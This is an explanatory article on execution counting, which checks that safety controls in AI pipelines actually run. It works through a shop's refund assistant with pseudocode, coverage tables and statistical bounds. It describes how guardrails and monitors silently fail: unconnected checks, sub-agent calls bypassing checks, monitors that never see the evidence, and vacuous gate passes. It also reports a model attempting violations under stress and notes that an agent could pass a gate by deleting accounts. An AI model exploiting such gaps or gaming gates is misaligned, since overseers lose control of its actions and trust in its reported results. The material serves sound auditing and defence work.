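# Execution counting in AI pipelines: checking that a safety control actually runs

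## What does it mean to ask whether a safety control ran?

An AI pipeline is the software that surrounds a language model and turns the model's output into something that a person reads or another program carries out. Each identifiable step in the pipeline, such as a call to the model, a search, a call to an outside tool or a scoring routine, is a pipeline element. A control, such as a guard, filter or check, is an element meant to prevent, block, change or flag unsafe behaviour. In execution counting, an auditor runs the pipeline on a known set of cases, records every call to a control, and compares the total with the number of calls that should have happened. The method is borrowed from program profiling, software testing, access control and financial auditing. It is not an established standard for AI systems, and most of the directly relevant research consists of preprints from 2026.

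### An assistant with three controls

Suppose a shop's AI assistant answers customers and can issue refunds. A customer's message first goes to an input filter, which looks for abusive or manipulative requests. The model then reads the message and either drafts a reply or proposes a tool call, in this case a request to the refund system. Before that request goes out, a tool-call check compares it with the shop's refund rules. An output filter checks any reply before it reaches the customer.

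Developers can assemble such a pipeline from existing parts. *AgentTrust* (2026), a preprint on intercepting agents' tool calls, surveys several of them. Llama Guard is a small language model that classifies inputs and outputs, and the NeMo Guardrails toolkit supports controls on inputs, outputs and tool calls. LangChain and LlamaIndex, two frameworks for building pipelines, provide hook points where developers can attach controls, but include no safety rules. In these frameworks, a safety control at a hook point runs only if the developer has attached one and the program still reaches that point.

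### What a safety score leaves out

Suppose the shop tests its assistant on 100 harmful requests and the assistant refuses every one. This doesn't establish that the filters caused the refusals, because models also refuse as a result of their training, and the score counts both kinds of refusal together.

Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, separated the guard's refusals from the model's. When a guard of the kind they studied blocks a request, the pipeline returns a fixed refusal text and never queries the model. Refusals that exactly match that text therefore came from the guard, and any others must have come from the model. With one text-reading guard in front of two models, the guard's share of the refusals was 0% when the harmful request was in an image and 41–45% when the guard read the text an attacker would send. It was 99% when the evaluators gave the guard the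 plain request behind a disguised one, which no deployed guard would have. In another comparison, two pipelines refused 100 and 91 requests out of 100, with the guard producing 99 of the refusals in the first and none in the second. Zhang and colleagues note that they measured which component refused, not whether the pipeline was safe, so the second pipeline may be safe even though its guard contributed nothing to that result.

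A model's unaided good behaviour is useful, but it is a poor substitute for a control because nothing forces the model to repeat it. *Stop Means Stop* (2026), a preprint on stop and cancel commands in agent frameworks, reports a cancellation task in which Claude finished its lookups and then held back from the consequential tool call in 20 of 100 runs. The preprint describes this as "a disposition, not an enforced guarantee".

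A score can also be good because no test case needed the control. In the same preprint, three models almost never produced the hazardous kind of plan under study, in which a model bundles several tool calls together. When the researchers removed the dangerous tool and left only harmless reads, GPT-4o still bundled its calls in 12 of 15 trials, while the three models did so in none of 90. Their low rates were no evidence of caution, because they were not bundling calls at all through that access route. A control tested on them would have had almost nothing to stop.

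*Doc2Harness* (2026), a benchmark for the software around coding agents, guards against a similar mistake. One of its tests passes if the contents of a forbidden file are absent from the requests sent to the model. An implementation whose reading tool never puts any file contents into a request would also pass, even though it enforces nothing. *Four Ways to Forge a Bundle My Own Verifier Calls Clean* (2026) calls this result a vacuous pass, meaning that a verifier accepts although the intended check was absent, was bypassed, or never examined its target.

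People can also make the opposite mistake and credit the model for what a control did. In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026), Llama 3.1 attempted violations in 82% of cases under one kind of stress, but only 41% took effect because external enforcement stopped the rest. Counting only the harm that occurred would have made the model look more restrained than it was.

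### Six claims inside "the control worked"

A statement that a control worked contains at least six claims. Each can be false while the ones above it are true.

1. The control is constructed: it is present in the code, or the program has created it in memory.
2. It is connected: a path that the running program takes can lead to it.
3. It is invoked: the program actually calls it during the run.
4. It receives the relevant evidence.
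5. Its decision takes effect in time.
6. Its decision is correct.

A control that was built but never connected to the live system is the easiest failure to overlook, because the control can have good tests. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) lists a scanner for unregistered agents as part of its own governance system, but the scanner is a tested library that nothing calls. Tests call the library directly, so they pass whether or not the live system calls it. The preprint also describes a verifier that reported that it was ready for fifty days while it verified nothing.

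A control can even be part of the sequence and still be unreachable. *Trace2Policy* (2026) describes a system that decides shipping cases in layers, with a language-model gate in the seventh. According to the documentation, under 1% of cases used the model. The measured share was 0%, because the sixth layer decided every case that reached it.

An execution count is the number of times an element was invoked in a stated set of runs. It needs a denominator, which is the number of opportunities, or events on which the control should have been invoked. An opportunity without an invocation is a skip. Jeon (2026), in *Silent Success*, describes a software release gate, an automatic test that decides whether a new version may go ahead. The gate reported a pass on a run in which one part had completed neither of its two checks and another had completed only six of eight. A database had not been set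 up, so the affected checks raised errors, and the gate counted violations only among checks that returned a result. Builds kept passing for about two weeks. When Jeon made the gate compare the number of completed checks with the number expected, the next build failed with the same count of six out of eight. This is one anonymised deployment that outsiders cannot inspect, and its pipeline analysed sensor data, but the same error can occur in any gate that counts violations. The case also shows why a report must state whether it counts invocations or completed checks, since a check that starts and then crashes has been invoked but has checked nothing.

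A count can show that a control ran every time it should have, but not what input it received. *Monitor-Validity Failures* (Liao, 2026) describes guardrails that inspect one field of a request while a newer request format carries the user's text in another. The application completes normally and the guardrail runs, but on an empty or outdated view of the request. Similarly, in the image experiment, the software dropped the image before calling the text-only guard.

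Missing evidence and bad judgement can produce the same wrong verdict, and a count alone cannot distinguish them. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026), a study of monitors for long-running agents, assigned each failure to the earliest stage that went wrong. In one component of the study, which tested three monitors on 484 items each, between 19% and 26% of failures arose because the monitor never selected the right file or never saw the relevant passage. In the other 74–81%, the evidence was visible to the monitor, but it failed to identify or report the decision correctly. Engineers could fix the first group of failures by changing what reaches the monitor, but this would not fix the second.

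A correct decision can also have no effect. In the case that Liao treats as representative, a pattern detector in NeMo Guardrails found a forbidden pattern and returned a positive result, but the framework had no mapping from that result to the decision to block, so the output went through. The repaired version blocked the same test text. A decision can also come too late. In the refund assistant example, a check that finishes after the refund system has paid may be useful for accounting, but it can't prevent the payment. Koch (2026), in *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls*, therefore reserves runtime enforcement for cases in which later review would come too late.

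People who ask whether a filter is any good usually want to know whether its decisions are correct, and proof that it ran does not show that. In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) built a system that gives users cryptographic proof that a named guardrail ran before a response reached them. This is stronger evidence that the guardrail ran than a developer's word. Yet Llama Guard 3, one of the guardrails in their experiments, missed nearly half of the unsafe items (recall 0.54), and about four in ten of its alarms were false (precision 0.59). They warn against presenting proof that a guardrail ran as proof of safety.

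An execution count directly shows only whether the control was invoked. A count above zero also implies that the control was constructed and connected, at least in the runs counted, because a program cannot call a control that does not exist or that it cannot reach. An auditor can test whether evidence reaches the control by placing a canary, a harmless marker that the control should recognise, where the evidence should travel. Checking whether a decision took effect requires looking at what happened downstream, and checking whether it was correct requires examples whose right answer is already known. A count of calls also does not reveal actions that never reached the control. Complete mediation addresses this gap by requiring every relevant action to pass through the control before it takes effect.

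### Reading the code and observing the runs

There are two broad ways to gather this evidence. Static inspection means reading code, configuration and documentation without running the system. Behavioural audit means observing runs, either as they happen or through their records.

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) explains what scanning an agent's code before deployment can establish. Its example is an agent that reads customer records, drafts an email and sends it. A scan might find that the email tool keeps no structured log of its calls, or that the customer-record query has no place for a human approval. Such findings flag likely gaps but do not prove that anything will go wrong, and a clean scan cannot guarantee that the properties visible in the code will hold at runtime. The paper also cites a scan of six well-known open-source agent projects that produced 617 security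 findings, 269 of them critical. It treats these figures as a sign of poor conditions for auditing, not as a measurement of how any run behaved.

Code and documentation can mislead even a careful reader. The figure of under 1% in the shipping system's documentation described an earlier version, before a developer moved the default branch ahead of the language-model gate. In another of Jeon's cases, the repository declared a database table with three columns, but the live table had eight, which no one could have discovered from the repository alone.

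Static inspection has the advantage that it can cover branches no test exercises. The two methods work best together, and *Real Computation or Merely Naming?* (2026) gives an example. Its researchers had AI agents read the code of 25 modules in an agent system and trace whether each module's value reached any output. A value that ended up in a log or decorative text did not count unless it could change behaviour. In a separate experiment, the researchers then intervened on 11 of the modules while the system was running. The verdicts on the other 14 are based only on reading the code, and the researchers did not measure how consistently the AI readers judged.

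Behavioural audit covers only the runs that someone observed, and only what the record captured. Nian and colleagues note that a missing step in a record may mean that the step did not occur or that nobody recorded it. Markers at the start and end of each phase might distinguish the two, but they regard this as an open measurement problem. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026), a study of silent failures in one working agent system, requires every new guard to be tested by introducing the violation it targets, watching the guard fire, and then undoing the change. A test case of this kind, known in advance to require the control's action, is called a positive control. If neither the guard nor the counter responds to it, a record of ordinary runs with no activations is very weak evidence that no violations occurred.

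### The precedent in financial auditing

Auditors of company accounts already use a version of this distinction. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board's auditing standard *AS 2201* covers public companies' internal controls over financial reporting. Suppose a company requires a second manager to approve every large payment. The auditor tests the rule's design effectiveness by asking whether it would prevent or detect material errors and fraud if people with the necessary authority and competence followed it. To test operating effectiveness, the auditor asks whether the control operates as designed and whether the person performing it has that authority and competence. Setting the threshold for "large" too high would be a design deficiency, while paying without the second approval when the threshold is sensible would be an operating deficiency.

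The standard also ranks tests of a control from weakest to strongest: asking staff, observing the work, inspecting documents and re-performing the control. Asking alone is never enough to conclude that a control is effective. Auditors must test the control directly and may not infer its effectiveness from an absence of errors in the accounts. Likewise, a good safety score does not show that an AI system's filters are working. Under a similar provision for outsourced work, a report that describes a service provider's controls without testing them is no evidence that they operate. An AI vendor's list of guardrails should arguably count for no more.

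The analogy is loose in places. Operating effectiveness requires more than invocation. A manager who signs every payment without reading it would have a perfect signature count but would not have reviewed anything. Koch's definition of assurance evidence for AI agents is closer to the six claims, because it covers which controls exist, whether they executed and with what effect. The PCAOB's standard also allows that a control may be effective despite some deviations, because internal control offers reasonable, not absolute, assurance. A shop could reasonably accept one skipped check on a small refund, but that tolerance is much harder to defend when a single skipped check lets through an irreversible action.

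## How are executions counted in an AI pipeline?

Programmers were counting how often parts of a program run long before AI pipelines existed. Knuth (1971), in *An empirical study of FORTRAN programs*, reported on a three-month study of how people used FORTRAN, a programming language common in scientific work. He mainly concluded that a program's "profile", a table of how often each statement runs, is important, and he thought keeping such profiles should become standard practice in all computer systems. Ingalls (1972), in *Execution Time Analyzer*, a patent for an early FORTRAN profiler, described three steps: insert counters into the program, run the edited version, and print the exact number of executions beside each statement.

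An auditor of an AI pipeline counts how often each filter or tool call runs, much as a programmer looking for slow code counts how often each statement runs. The main difference is that the auditor also needs a denominator, the number of times the filter or tool call should have run.

*Optimally Profiling and Tracing Programs* (Ball and Larus, 1994) distinguishes profiling, which counts how often each block of code runs, from tracing, which records the order in which the blocks run. The counts can be calculated from a complete trace. An audit of safety controls usually needs a trace, because counts alone can't show whether a tool-call check ran before the tool did and on the right call.

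### The counting procedure

The auditor starts by listing the pipeline's elements and writing down when each control should run. In the shop's refund assistant, the input filter should run once for each customer message, the tool-call check once for each tool call the model proposes, and the output filter once for each reply. Each control should run before the message, call or reply goes any further.

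These rules define the opportunities, and the auditor should set them before the run. An auditor who sets them afterwards may be tempted to explain away a missing call by deciding that the control wasn't needed there. Writing the rules also raises questions that the developers may never have settled, such as whether a refund request needs a second check when the software resends it after a timeout.

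Next comes the counter. It belongs at the control's entry, so that it records a call even if the control then crashes. Completion, errors and decisions get records of their own. A gap between entries and completions would have exposed the fault in Jeon's release gate, which ignored checks that had raised errors. In pseudocode, the counter is a function wrapped around the control:

```
function counted_control(input, case_id, event_id):
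    record("entered", case_id, event_id)
    try:
        decision = control(input)
    if an error occurs:
        record("failed", case_id, event_id, error)
        pass the error on
    record("completed", case_id, event_id, decision)
    return decision
```

The line that passes the error on matters because, without it, the wrapper could turn a fail-closed pipeline, which stops when a control crashes, into a fail-open one, which keeps running.

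Each record carries a case identifier for the test case and an event identifier for the particular message, tool call or reply. Without an event identifier, the auditor would have to match checks to tool calls by their times. That is unreliable because the order of two steps in a log does not establish that the second depended on the first. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a preprint survey of 71 works on recording what agents do, makes this point. The identifiers also have to be passed along when the work moves to another agent or process. If some records arrive without them, the auditor should report those records as unmatched, because discarding them would make checks that ran look as if they had been skipped.

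The auditor then runs the evaluation on a fixed set of cases, including a few positive controls, and compares two lists of events for each control:

```
for each case:
    for each control:
        expected   = events on which the rule requires the control
        entered    = distinct events with an "entered" record
        skips      = events in expected but not in entered
        unexpected = events in entered but not in expected
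        report skips, unexpected, failures and repeated entries
```

The list of expected events has to come from outside the control's own records, since a control that never ran leaves no record of the events it missed.

### An example with 200 cases

Suppose the shop runs 200 cases, each with one customer message and one reply, and the model makes 340 tool calls across them. The counters give the following totals.

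| Control | Opportunities | Invocations | Invocations ÷ opportunities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input filter | 200 | 200 | 100% |
| Tool-call check | 340 | 291 | 85.6% |
| Output filter | 200 | 0 | 0% |

If the 291 invocations of the tool-call check belong to 291 different tool calls, the check has 340 − 291 = 49 skips and covers 85.6% of its opportunities. The per-case counts show that all 49 skips are in cases where the main agent delegated part of the work to a sub-agent, a second agent with its own access to the tools. This rules out random failure, which the overall percentage alone could not do.

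This pattern suggests that the developers attached the check to the main agent only. To confirm this, the auditor needs records that name the agent that made each unchecked call, as well as the case. If the sub-agents made exactly those 49 calls, the check covers all of the main agent's calls but none of the sub-agents' calls. Adding more cases without delegation would then raise the percentage but not fix the fault.

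The output filter's count of zero needs more investigation, because a disconnected filter or a broken counter would produce the same result.

The input filter can skip some cases even when its total matches the number of cases. Suppose it ran once in 190 cases, twice in 5 and not at all in the remaining 5. The total is still 190 + 10 + 0 = 200, because the five duplicate runs offset the five skips. Five messages reached the model unfiltered, so coverage is 195 out of 200, or 97.5%, which only the per-case comparison shows.

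Profilers have a similar problem. In *Efficient Path Profiling*, Ball and Larus note that counting how often each block and each jump between blocks ran only approximates how often the program followed each complete path, so they counted the paths themselves.

### Deriving some counts from others

The simplest way to profile a program is to put a counter in every block, but according to Ball and Larus, this uses too many counters and increments them more often than necessary. Their method represents each procedure as a graph whose points are blocks of code and whose lines are possible jumps between them. Every execution that enters a block must also leave it, so the counts on a block's incoming lines have the same total as those on its outgoing lines.

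Because of this rule, some counts can be calculated from others. The algorithm chooses a spanning tree, a set of lines that connects all the points without forming a loop, and places counters only on the lines outside the tree. A spanning tree of V points has V − 1 lines, so a graph with E lines needs E − V + 1 counters. The algorithm calculates the remaining counts by addition and subtraction. It puts the busiest lines in the tree so that counters are updated less often.

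The refund assistant has a small version of this graph. Each tool call from the model goes either through the check or around it. The model made 340 calls and 291 entered the check, so the other 49 must have gone around it, even though that path has no counter.

The subtraction works only if the graph is right. Ball and Larus assume that the possible jumps within a procedure can be worked out from its code. In an AI pipeline, the model chooses tools during the run, and a configuration file may decide which controls are active, so an auditor's graph can easily omit a path. An auditor who assumed that every tool call passed through the check, and derived the check's count from the number of tool calls, would get 340. The auditor should count a control's executions and its opportunities to run separately, and use derived counts only for cross-checking.

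Crashes also make the calculated counts wrong, because a control that raises an error has an entry but no normal exit. Ball and Larus extended the algorithm to handle procedures that exceptions end early. An audit handles these cases with the separate records of completion and failure.

### Instruments and their blind spots

The wrapper in the pseudocode is the most direct way to count executions, but it counts only calls that go through it. If another part of the program obtained a reference to the original control before the developer added the wrapper, calls through that reference are not recorded. The wrapper also records nothing when the program skips the control, so the auditor needs a second wrapper around the refund system's client to count the opportunities for the control to run.

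Many frameworks offer callbacks, functions that the framework runs at certain events, such as the start of a model call or the end of a tool call. They take little work to set up and can cover a whole pipeline at once. However, they miss model and tool calls made outside the framework, and they may miss a sub-agent that does not inherit them.

That gap can make a broken control look complete. Suppose the shop attaches both the tool-call check and the opportunity counter as callbacks on the main agent, and the sub-agents inherit neither. The record would show full coverage, with 291 opportunities and 291 invocations, because neither count would include the 49 unchecked calls.

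Code coverage tools record which lines of a program ran, and some also record how many times. They can reveal a control whose code never ran. But they usually add up results over a whole session, without recording case identifiers or the control's decisions. They also cannot tell whether the live pipeline called the control or a test called it directly, so the auditor should collect coverage only during the evaluation. When a control runs as a separate service, coverage of the main program shows only the line that sends the request.

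External logs, such as the refund system's ledger or a model provider's usage records, are kept by the systems that the pipeline calls. They offer the best protection against the callback problem because the refund system logs a request no matter which agent sent it. But they don't include calls that the check blocked, or runs of a filter that works inside the pipeline without contacting another system. If the check blocked 12 of the 340 proposed calls and nothing went wrong, the outside systems should have received 328.

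Whichever instruments the auditor chooses, the auditor should base the count on records that the running software produced. Wang and colleagues call these instrumented records. They distinguish them from inferred records, which a person or model assigns afterwards, and declared records, which the agent reports about itself. They consider declared records the weakest. If the assistant writes "I have checked the refund policy", that is a declared record and should not count as an execution of the tool-call check.

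In their survey, Wang and colleagues also recommend making a tool-using agent auditable by logging each step rather than each token, since finer logging reveals no new relations between steps. An execution count likewise needs only one set of records per call. Whether the instrument produced those records correctly and whether anyone could have altered them are separate questions.

### Trace spans and the OpenTelemetry conventions

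A trace span records one operation's name, start and end, and usually links it to the larger operation that contains it. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, defines a common format for spans so that different monitoring products can read them. Its *Semantic conventions for generative AI systems* extends the format to AI software, with shared definitions for events, metrics, model spans and agent spans.

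OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* uses a model span to represent a call to a model that generates a response or requests a tool call. It recommends that the span's name consist of the operation and the model. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* adds spans for creating an agent, invoking an agent or a workflow, and executing a tool.

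These conventions are more useful for counting opportunities than for counting controls. If every tool call produces an execute-tool span, the auditor can count the 340 calls in the example from those spans. The agent page lists no span type for safety controls. Honeycomb, which sells monitoring software, lists nine operation names in its documentation, and none is for a guard or filter. A filter that is a language model might appear as an ordinary chat operation, identifiable only by the model's name. A filter that matches text patterns would probably leave no span unless the developer added one.

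Honeycomb's documentation helps with the per-case comparison. It requires a conversation identifier and an agent name on every span, and says each agent in a multi-agent workflow should have a unique name. With those fields, the auditor in the example could find out whether the 49 unchecked calls came from sub-agents.

The conventions are also still changing. OpenTelemetry still marked them as "Development" in May 2026, according to Greptime (2026), a database company that compiled the changes in each release. Version 1.37 renamed the attribute that identifies the model's provider. Version 1.40 added a span for retrieval. Version 1.41 required the name of each execute-tool span to include the tool's name, and split the agent-invocation span into two kinds. TrueFoundry, another software vendor, reports on an undated page that the conventions have since moved to their own repository and remain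 in Development.

Renaming spans can change a count even when the pipeline hasn't changed. A query that looks for an exact span name may find hundreds of tool calls before an upgrade and none afterwards. Old and new names can also coexist, because OpenTelemetry lets existing software use the format from version 1.36 or earlier by default until someone opts in to the newer one. If the main agent and a sub-agent run on software of different ages, a query written for one format can miss the other agent entirely. Running a positive control after each upgrade would catch this.

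### How a count goes wrong

Retries inflate counts. If a filter times out and the software calls it again, one message produces two entries. Counting distinct event identifiers removes the duplicate, and an attempt number on each record still shows that the first call failed. The reverse case is more serious. The check approves a refund once, but the connection drops and the software sends the refund twice. The rule the auditor wrote at the start determines whether the second request counts as a skipped check.

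Caching means storing a result and reusing it later. If the input filter has approved a message, the pipeline may reuse that verdict when the same text arrives again. A counter inside the filter then shows a skip, even though the message received a decision. The auditor should record reused verdicts separately, because an old verdict may be wrong if the rules have changed since. A cached reply may also go straight to the customer without passing the output filter.

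Large pipelines often run several processes in parallel, each with its own memory. A counter in one process misses the calls in the others. A shared counter can lose a call if two processes both read 290 before either writes back 291. Writing a separate record for each call, with a unique identifier, avoids updating a shared number.

Monitoring systems often keep only a sample of traces to save money, so a span may be missing only because the system discarded its trace. Ball and Larus draw a similar contrast between their exact counts and the Unix tool prof, which estimates where a program spends its time by sampling it at intervals. Such estimates work well for finding slow code but poorly for finding rare skips. If the system keeps each case's trace with a probability of 10%, independently of the others, there is a 59% chance that it will keep none of the traces from the five unfiltered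 cases in the earlier example (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59), so it is better to turn sampling off for an audit.

Finally, records can go missing. Software often holds them in memory and sends them in batches, so a crash can destroy the records of the calls just before it. Losing a control's entry record makes it look as if the control was skipped when it actually ran, and losing the record of an opportunity hides a real skip. Sequence numbers can reveal a missing record, such as when they jump from 57 to 59, but they can't reveal records lost after the last one that arrived.

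There is no agreed way to measure how complete a trace is, but Wang and colleagues suggest building a reference system that records everything and scoring the system under test against it. An auditor could do this on a small scale by running a scripted case with a known number of tool calls and checking that every call appears in the trace. Wang and colleagues also propose checking whether a trace is internally consistent, which needs no outside reference. For the refund assistant, that would mean counting the tool calls that started before their check had finished.

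### Call sites and recorded calls in one experiment

*Code-Guided Reasoning for Small Language Models* (Biswas, Patel and colleagues, 2026), a preprint about answering multiple-choice questions, compares code with execution records. For each question, a stronger model wrote a short Python program that called a small model, sometimes more than once, and chose a final answer from its replies. The program called a model rather than a safety control, but the counting problem is the same. The researchers also put each question to the small model directly. They kept 20,498 results from six small models on nine sets of questions.

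The preprint reports a scan of 3,569 of the generated programs for call sites, the places in the code where a program calls the small model. Two programs had 11 call sites, and the rest had 10 or fewer. The logs recorded as many as 90 calls for a single result, though the median was 6 and 95% of results had 15 or fewer. The preprint gives the mean as 7.18 in one place and 7.23 in another.

The number of call sites in a program is neither a minimum nor a maximum for the number of calls, because a call site can run many times or never. One program for a science question contained three call sites, one for an analysis, one for a verification, and one that ran only if the first two answers disagreed, so it could make two or three calls. A single call site inside a loop could make dozens.

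Biswas and colleagues do not say what produced the 90 calls. The surrounding software could retry invalid answers up to three times, but even four complete runs of a program with 11 call sites would make only 44 calls if each site ran once per run. Loops are a plausible explanation, since the instructions to the stronger model allowed them.

Those instructions also asked for at most ten calls per program, but nothing in the running software enforced the limit, and the logs show that some results exceeded it. Anyone who read only the instructions would have believed the limit held. The scan of the code would have seemed to support that belief, since only two of the 3,569 programs were over the limit. Biswas and colleagues recommend that the next version enforce call limits while the programs run.

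The counts also affect how to read the experiment's main result. Average accuracy rose from 38.11% to 66.21% with the programs, across the pairs of model and question set in which the small model answered at least one question correctly on its own. But over all the results, the small models processed about seven times as many tokens with the programs as without them. The researchers did not test the small models with the same number of calls and no program, so they do not claim that the code itself caused the improvement.

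The researchers also found gaps in the logs. Records of the programs' calls to the small model existed for 20,492 of the 20,498 results, but the researchers could not match any of the results to records of the calls in which the stronger model wrote the programs. A count based on those records would be zero, but the stronger model had clearly run, because the programs it wrote still existed.

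## What follows from a count of zero, or from a full count?

A count of zero has three common explanations: nothing in the running pipeline calls the control, the control works but no case required it, or it ran but a broken counter recorded nothing. The shop's output filter should have run on all 200 replies, so a lack of suitable cases cannot explain its zero. For a control that applies only to some cases, all three explanations are possible.

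Suppose the shop also has an approval check, which holds any refund above £500 until a manager approves it, and its count after 200 cases is zero. The auditor can look through the tool calls the model proposed. If none was for a refund above £500, the count would be zero whether the check was working or disconnected.

### Telling the explanations apart

To find out which, the auditor can run a positive control, here a case with a £600 refund, then check the counter and what happened to the refund.

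| Count after the test | The refund | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Waits for approval | The check and the counter both work, and no earlier case required the check |
| 0 | Waits for approval | The check works but the counter is broken |
| 0 | Goes out | The check is disconnected, or both the check and the counter are broken |
| 1 | Goes out | The check ran but did not stop the refund |

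If the refund goes out and the count stays at zero, the auditor can call the check directly. If the count then rises, the counter works and the pipeline is not reaching the check. If the refund is held and the count stays at zero, the auditor should confirm that the check stopped it, since the refund system may have its own limit. The result covers only the path the test took.

The model may also not propose the £600 refund, and then the test never reaches the check. The auditor can replace the model with a stand-in that always proposes it, but should leave the rest of the pipeline alone, because stand-ins often accept things that the real components would reject. In *Bounded Loops*, a preprint about their own software for running AI agents, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) describe an installer whose test passed because a fake Python interpreter accepted every install. Many real systems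 refuse that kind of install.

The auditor also needs a case that the check should let through, such as a £20 refund, because a check that held every refund would pass the £600 test. Bhardwaj and colleagues took a similar precaution in an experiment that compared an agent's number of attempts with their prediction. Their script printed no results until one known run had finished its work and another had stalled, as each should. They point out that software that ran nothing could otherwise have shown zero attempts on both sides, which would have looked like perfect agreement.

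A count can also be too high. In the same experiment, a run that reached its limit of ten attempts added an eleventh row to the log to record the stop, so counting rows would have given 11 attempts instead of 10. The error appeared only in runs that hit the limit, so a positive control that stopped earlier would not have revealed it.

### When no case required the control

A control for rare cases may have a count of zero because the evaluation was too small. If each case independently has a probability *p* of requiring the control, the chance that none of *n* cases requires it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If one case in 200 involves a refund above £500, *p* is 0.5%, and the chance that 200 cases include no such refund is 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 37%. The shop would need 598 cases for a 95% chance of including at least one. Writing a single £600 refund case would take much less work.

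Bhardwaj and colleagues found a fault of this kind in their own software's rule for stopping an agent after three attempts without progress. At one time, the rule never worked for any agent that ran as a separate process, because the software looked for changes by comparing the agent's files with a snapshot that was never updated. Runs in which the agent kept making progress could not reveal the fault. To test the repaired rule, they made agents stall after 0, 1, 2 or 4 useful attempts, and the runs stopped after 3, 4, 5 and 7 attempts, as predicted.

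An auditor could truthfully report that every refund above £500 went through the approval check even if there were no such refunds. This is another vacuous pass, a term from formal verification, in which software checks whether a design obeys a rule in every possible run. A standard example is the rule that an acknowledgement eventually follows every request. *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010) explains that any system that never sends a request satisfies this rule. It quotes Beer and colleagues, who reported in 1997 that typically 20% of rules passed vacuously in the first verification runs of a new hardware design. In their experience, a vacuous pass always pointed to a real problem in the design, the rule or the assumed environment.

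To detect a vacuous pass, a verification tool can replace the acknowledgement in the rule with something impossible. The new rule can hold only if no request ever occurs, so if the design satisfies it, the original pass was vacuous. Beer and colleagues also described how to generate an example run that contains a request and obeys the rule, which serves much the same purpose as a positive control. *LASA* (2025), a preprint on using language models to write security rules for chip designs, also covers vacuity checking.

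A system can even make a rule's condition false by its own actions. In the preprint *Realizability Is Not Enough*, Conner, Luzier and colleagues (2026) generated controllers, programs that choose a robot's next action, from rules of the form "if the environment behaves as assumed, the robot reaches its goal". In a simulated delivery task, one assumption was that an unfinished move would eventually succeed. But a move can succeed only if the controller attempts it, and one controller could get stuck repeating a different action forever. When it did, the assumption was false, so the controller satisfied the rule without finishing the delivery.

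Bhardwaj and colleagues found vacuous passes in software for AI agents. Their system runs an agent repeatedly until a gate, an automatic check on the agent's work, accepts the result. One gate required a set of accounts to balance and every transaction to have a category. An empty ledger meets both conditions, so an agent could have passed by deleting the accounts. Another gate was supposed to catch invented legal citations, but it recognised a citation only if the series of law reports was on its reference list. When a document contained an invented citation to an unlisted series, the gate found nothing to check and passed it. An approval check that supplied its own list of large refunds could fail in the same way.

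One paper counts 47 gate defects in a catalogue that had already passed review. It classes all 47 as vacuous, although 2 of the gates rejected correct work and 11 reported bad work as impossible to judge. It proposes that each gate confirm that the thing it checks exists and, where possible, is present in the expected amount.

An execution audit should therefore report 0 invocations out of 0 opportunities as "not measured", never as full coverage. Bhardwaj and colleagues applied the same rule to their own results. One set of test cases contained no correct work for a gate to wrongly reject, so their table says "not measured" rather than zero errors.

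### What a full count supports

Now suppose that the input filter ran on all 200 messages. It might still skip messages in future, and the count can put a limit on how often. If the true skip rate is *q* and opportunities are independent, the chance of seeing no skips in *n* opportunities is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *q* at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *q*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *q* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

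If the control runs at all 200 opportunities, the 95% upper bound on its skip rate is 1.5%. If the true rate were higher, more than 95% of evaluations this size would contain at least one skip.

The bound is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The statistician Hanley published this "rule of three" in 1983. Eypasch and colleagues recommended it to surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), because surgeons might otherwise assume that a technique is safe when none of their patients has had a particular complication.

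Lowering the bound to 0.1% takes about 3,000 opportunities without a skip. Even then, a shop with 10,000 messages a day could have ten go unfiltered.

### When the bound fails

The calculation assumes that each opportunity is an independent draw from the conditions the live system will face, which is often not true in AI pipelines.

In the simplest example, the filter is switched on in the evaluation but off in the live system, so the live skip rate is 100%. All 200 opportunities in the evaluation tested the same setting, so they amount to one observation about configuration.

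Skips may also depend on the path through the pipeline, as with the sub-agents' unchecked tool calls in the shop's evaluation. No number of cases would have revealed those skips if none involved delegation. If sub-agents make 10% of the tool calls in the live system, the true skip rate is 10%, but the formula would give a bound of 0.1% after 3,000 main-agent calls with no skips.

Opportunities within a case may not be independent either. Suppose an evaluation has 60 cases with 50 tool calls each, or 3,000 calls in total. If one setting at the start of a case decides whether the check covers all of its calls or none, the auditor has only 60 independent observations. The bound is then 4.9% of cases rather than 0.1% of calls. With weaker dependence, the bound lies somewhere in between, but the auditor can't tell where from a record with no skips, because estimating the dependence requires seeing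 how skips cluster.

Finally, live cases may differ from test cases. Bhardwaj and colleagues measured the effect of such a difference, though for wrong verdicts instead of skips. They altered finished work so that it no longer met its requirements, and their repaired gates accepted none of 209 altered versions. A slightly different formula gave them an upper bound of 1.8% on the acceptance rate. But they had used the same test cases to find and repair the gates' faults. When they left the gates unchanged and damaged the work in new ways, the gates accepted 23.3% of the bad versions. The 1.8% bound was calculated correctly, but it applied only to the kinds of damage in the original test.

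### Choosing cases by path

If a control is connected on some paths but not others, one case on an untested path can reveal more than hundreds on a path that has already passed. Suppose that sub-agents make 10% of the shop's tool calls and that 2% of all calls are retries after a timeout. If the two are unrelated, 0.2% of calls are retries by a sub-agent. An evaluation with 340 ordinary tool calls then has a 51% chance of including no such retries, and an evaluation would need about 1,500 calls for a 95% chance of including at least one.

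The auditor could instead write four cases, covering a first attempt and a retry for both the main agent and a sub-agent. If two configurations are in use, that makes eight. When the fault always occurs on a given path, one case per path is enough to find it.

Bhardwaj and colleagues found that their measuring software could detect only gates that ran as commands. Agent tasks with other kinds of gate, such as test suites, produced no results and were not counted, even as errors or exclusions. A safeguard against unjustified exclusions also missed these tasks because it identified eligible tasks in the same way. Repairing the software raised coverage from 34 tasks to 57, and the researchers only then discovered that one gate would accept an empty ledger. More tests on the original 34 tasks would have lowered the calculated bound without testing that gate.

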